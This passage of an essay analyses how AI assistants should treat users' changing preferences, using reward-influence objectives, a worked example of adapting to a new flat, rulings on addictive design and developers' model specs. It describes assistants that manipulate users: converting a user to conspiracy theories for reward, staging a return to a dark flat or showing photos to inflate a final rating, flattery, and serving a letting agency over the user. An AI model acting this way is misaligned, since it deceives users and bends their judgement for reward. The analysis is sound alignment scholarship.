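Studies of stated preferences support leaving the matter to the person's own judgement, since people who got help describing the feed they wanted tended to prefer that feed. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship again, while a single session had no clear effect of that kind a month later. An assistant that asks its user how warm it should be may therefore get an answer that its own warmth helped produce. It could ask her before she starts, remind her of the answer later, and let her try a colder version for a couple of weeks before she decides. In the study, people came to like the cold versions more as they used them.

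### Courts and regulators

American courts have started to treat engaging design as a possible harm in itself. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury decided Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

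In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to Clausen and Fernandez (2026) in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Jury selection in another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October. The plaintiffs in that trial blame features such as endless scrolling. Such features can keep someone on an app whether or not the content gets stronger, so these cases don't establish whether feeds show people increasingly strong content.

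*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the term "addictive design" has appeared for the first time in the operative provisions of proposed EU legislation. The term is in both the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described it the next day.

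The Digital Fairness Act would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This leaves the decision to the person, much as the considered-judgement view recommends. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, but her objection is a good one. The woman might turn off endless scrolling on the night she notices it is two in the morning. But someone who has never asked himself whether he wants to keep scrolling, like Frankfurt's wanton addict, will probably never look for the switch.

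## What different alignment objectives tell an assistant to do about adaptation

What a woman wants from a chatbot can change after a month with a warm one, as can her opinion of flats after a month in a new one. An assistant that tries to satisfy her therefore needs a rule, which AI researchers call an objective, for whether to count her evaluations from before, during or after the change.

### Eight objectives for a person who changes

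*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In that model, an agent acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The paper's version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as tastes, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the AI can influence which reward function does the scoring.

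In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each of three steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so an AI that maximises this total will convert him.

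Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would favor Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which self's preferences should take priority.

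They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person's evaluation at that moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | The AI may change the person in any way before then |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | Can lock in old wishes |
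| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI must leave the path of the person's evaluations unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Can still influence people, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
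| ParetoUD | Every self must find the plan at least as good as inaction, and no other such plan may be better for one self and as good for the rest | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks influence that people don't want or is too cautious to be practical. Training recommenders on engagement over time is close to using the real-time reward objective. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to using the final reward objective, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

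### The flat under each objective

The model of the flat, *h* = *v* − *b*, makes a simple test case. (The calculation is an illustration, not one of Carroll and colleagues' results.) Let the baseline *b* be the woman's cognitive state, so that each version of her scores a month at *v* minus her own baseline. Her baseline starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the assistant plans ten months ahead. These are the total scores for five plans:

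| Plan | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at once and stay | 8.0 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Slow climb | 9.0 | 27.5 | −17.5 |
| Move at once, but spend months 8 to 10 back in the dark flat | 1.0 | 28 | 23.0 |
| Move at once, with adaptation slowed to α = 0.1 | 26.1 | 40 | 13.9 |

Real-time reward is her total felt happiness, so an assistant can increase it by giving her ever better things or by suppressing her adaptation (lowering α).

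The assistant's advice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a treatment would stop her adapting altogether but cause her 20 points of misery at the start. Over six months, the flat brings 4 points with the treatment and 7.9 without it, so the assistant would advise against the treatment. Over twelve months, the figures are 28 and 8, so it would recommend it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will change a person if doing so permanently raises the average reward. But a system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait even when this later loses the user's trust.

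Under initial reward, the better flat is worth 4 every month, so the plan scores 40 whether or not her joy fades. This seems more sensible for a flat than for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

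The final-reward column gives the strangest result. At the end, the woman judges all ten months by her final baseline, so each extra point on that baseline lowers the total by 10 points. A tenth month in the good flat adds 4 points of circumstances, but it also raises her final baseline by 2, which subtracts 20. The assistant gets a higher total by sending her back to the dark flat for the last three months, so that she looks back on the first seven with gratitude. A real assistant would more likely do something easier, such as showing her photographs of the dark flat just before asking for a rating.

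Constrained real-time reward would forbid nearly all help, including every lasting improvement. If the assistant does nothing, her baseline stays at 0, and any improvement before the tenth month would raise it. The assistant could therefore offer her the flat only in month ten, when she has no time left to get used to it.

The other four objectives recommend moving at once. Without the assistant, her baseline would stay at 0, so natural shifts reward gives the same totals as initial reward. Myopic reward favors moving because it yields 4 points in the first month. Privileged reward and ParetoUD also favor moving, but for a different reason.

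Over ten months, a woman with a fixed baseline *b* gives any plan a total of

(total *v*) − 10*b*

With a baseline of 0, she scores the move at 40 and the slow climb at 27.5. With a baseline of 4, she scores them at 0 and −12.5. The gap is 12.5 both times because a higher baseline lowers every plan's score by the same amount. All her selves therefore rank the plans in the same order and want her to move. Real-time reward and final reward still favor a different plan, because under those objectives the plan determines which of her selves judges it.

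But her selves also give the same score to moving with normal adaptation and moving with slowed adaptation, because *v* is the same in both. They agree completely about what to provide but have no preference about whether to remove adaptation. The objectives that favour slowing adaptation do so only because a lower baseline raises the score, regardless of whether she wants to adapt more slowly.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score what happens in the world, not changes from one cognitive state to another, so the functions can't directly express a second-order preference such as the wish to stay delighted. They suggest that a richer model should be able to express such preferences. Anyone who thinks her considered judgement decides the matter needs that model.

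The set-up also assumes that her baseline is part of her cognitive state, when it could be a fact about her situation, like an empty fridge. Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether a person who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten has changed her preferences. If *b* is part of her situation, she has a single unchanging reward function, *v* − *b*, and no conflict between selves. Economists treat the baseline this way when they put past consumption into the utility function, and doing so commits the assistant to maximising felt happiness. The modeller therefore decides whether adaptation is a preference before the assistant learns anything about her.

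### When each pleasure has its own baseline

Her selves agree about the flat only because getting used to a better home lowers her score for every plan equally, but people also get used to particular things.

Suppose the assistant arranges one treat a month, either a dinner on the balcony worth 4 or a concert worth 3. Each kind of treat has its own baseline. At first she prefers the dinner. After two dinners, the baseline for dinners is 3, so another would feel like 1, while a concert would still feel like 3.

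| | Ten dinners | Ten concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Her score with her tastes at the start | 40 | 30 |
| Her score with her tastes after two dinners | 10 | 30 |

Now the selves conflict, and the choice of objective affects even what the assistant provides. Under initial reward, she gets a dinner every month, while real-time reward favours alternating treats. If each baseline halves in a month off, four months of alternating bring 12.25 points of felt happiness, compared with 7.5 for four dinners. Most people would probably prefer alternating too, so real-time reward gives good advice about these treats, which are more like the dumplings than the flat, where its advice was doubtful.

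Suppose she already has friends round for dinner every month without the assistant's help. Replacing one dinner with a concert would gain 2 points by her later tastes but lose 1 by her initial tastes. ParetoUD is cautious enough to rule out every such swap because of that loss, so the assistant can do nothing about the dinners, even when she is plainly bored with them.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for this conservatism, arguing that it would often recommend inaction. That is right about the dinners but too harsh as a general verdict, since ParetoUD would have moved the woman out of her dark flat. The proposal in *Constructive Alignment* is to accept that AI systems will influence what people want and to put limits on how they do it. It sets out five constraints:

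- **Inner coherence.** The AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. It would fail this test if it helped the woman chase a grander flat with money she was saving for her father's care.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she should have little wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't end up too far from where they would have been under some reference policy.
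- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI shouldn't make her factual errors worse where they shape what she wants. It couldn't let her expect lasting delight just to get her to sign a lease.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement relies on the person at the end, so by itself it has the weakness of final reward: an AI could change her until she approved. Bounded influence is there to prevent this, but its verdict depends heavily on the reference policy. Treat the woman's baseline as the preference in question and add up, month by month, how far it is from the reference:

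| Reference | Move, normal adaptation | Move, slowed adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in the dark flat | 32 | 14 |
| She moves and adapts normally | 0 | 18 |

Slowing her adaptation counts as less influence than simply helping her move if both are compared with her staying in the dark flat, because her baseline stays closer to where it began. If the comparison is with an ordinary move, slowing her adaptation is the only influence. The second comparison seems right if she was going to move anyway, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

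The paper lets the reference vary with the setting, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. It also acknowledges that no intervention is a poor reference when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. With that reference, relieving a smoker's tolerance would count against the assistant's limit on influence, but leaving her to smoke would not.

The formula for a second limit also needs repair. It is meant to control the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the reference at each moment, so a woman whose preferences jumped that distance overnight would pass as easily as one whose preferences took a year to move that far. The framework leaves others to choose the size of every limit, so an assistant can't yet use it to decide whether to slow anyone's adaptation.

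### From information to the set point

More practically, *Constructive Alignment* proposes that requirements should grow with a system's influence. Reminding a woman that the pleasure of a new flat fades needs less justification than permanently changing her mood. On that basis, we can roughly order the things an assistant might do about adaptation by what she must agree to, whether she can undo it, and who else gains.

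#### Informing

The mildest thing the assistant can do is tell her what happened after her earlier moves. This changes her forecast but not *b* or α. She needs to have agreed to the record-keeping, but the assistant hardly needs permission for each remark, provided she can tell it to stop. She can ignore the information but can't unlearn it. Timing also matters, since most people don't want to be told on their wedding day how quickly newlyweds' happiness usually fades.

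An assistant can use true information to serve someone other than its user. One owned by a letting agency could wait until a tenant's third month, remind her that her delight in her flat has gone, and mention that a larger one is available. She should therefore know who pays for the assistant, and it should be just as ready to tell her that her delight in the next flat will fade too.

#### Suggesting pauses or variety

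Here the assistant tries to change her experience, so she should be able to see what it is doing. It can suggest a break halfway through an album, but it shouldn't secretly cut off the music, even if she would enjoy the second half more. People often turn down breaks that would help them, which gives a well-meaning assistant a reason to interrupt without asking. It could instead get her permission in advance to interrupt now and then. If she dislikes the result, she can go back to playing albums straight through the next day.

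Variety usually means buying something, so sellers gain from it, but they rarely gain from pauses. An assistant that constantly recommends new experiences and never recommends a week without any deserves some suspicion.

#### Slowing adaptation on request

An assistant might help her practise appreciating the flat, and perhaps one day offer something stronger. The evidence that existing techniques slow adaptation is mixed, but suppose a technique lowered α to 0.1. It would act directly on her feelings, so the assistant should use it only if she asks, not because it infers that she would like it. Ideally she would ask before the move and confirm her request a few months later, when she knows what the fading is like.

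In the model, stopping the treatment is easy. After ten months of slowed adaptation she would still feel about 1.4 points of delight, which would fade at her normal rate over the next few months, as it would have done anyway. The danger is that she suffers a loss while her adaptation is still slowed. If she lost the flat after six months, her unhappiness would add up to about 19 points at the slowed rate, but to under 4 if her normal rate returned that day. An assistant should therefore slow adaptation only if it can stop quickly.

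She gains most from this, but her landlord gains too, because a tenant who is still delighted after two years will put up with a larger rent rise.

#### Altering the set point

A higher set point would affect everything she feels, including how she feels about having changed it. Her later approval is therefore weak evidence that the change was right, so the change has to be justified largely by what she thought beforehand. Some methods, such as gene editing, might be impossible to undo.

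Raising her set point is also the act that a badly chosen objective favours most. Adding 3 points to every month gives her 30 points over ten months, even if she stays in the dark flat and nothing there improves, while moving gives her 8. An assistant with real-time reward would therefore raise her mood and leave her where she was. Someone with severe depression may have excellent reasons to want a higher set point, but she should pursue it with a doctor who answers to her, and her assistant can help her find one.

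The order is only rough, because a hundred reminders a week could change a person more than one course of treatment. That is a good reason to add up influence over time, as *Constructive Alignment* does, rather than judge each act separately.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's idea of what people want.

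*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most relevant to adaptation, which concerns people who might change their minds. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully. It can point out those consequences and help the user reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made, because that risks paternalism.

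In the case of the flat, this allows the assistant to say that the woman's delight will probably fade by the fourth month, but not to skip booking the viewing on the grounds that she would come to agree. This is close to the considered-judgement view, with the present self deciding after hearing what a later self is likely to think. It also fits OpenAI's March 2026 statement that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A model that followed this wouldn't try to make people happier on its own initiative.

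Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The complaint applies to the quoted passage's example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. That case is fairly easy, since she will have calmed down by the evening and can see what she missed. But a woman who wants her delight to last and later stops wanting it may not have missed anything, so helping her reflect won't necessarily tell the assistant which of the two wishes to serve.

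Letting the present self decide is also less reassuring if the assistant has helped to shape that self. OpenAI has treated one form of this, emotional reliance, as a safety problem. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, alongside an update that more than 170 mental health experts helped with. OpenAI says the update, which aimed to guide people in distress towards real-world support, cut responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations by 65–80%. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants' distress at parting from an AI grew over several weeks, so tests of reliance ought to follow people for at least that long.

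Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. A rule can clearly forbid an assistant to act on a guess about what someone will want next year, but it is harder to write a rule for when a reminder that joy fades would be kind and when it would spoil an evening on the balcony. An assistant with good character might judge that better, but users would find it harder to predict what it would do.
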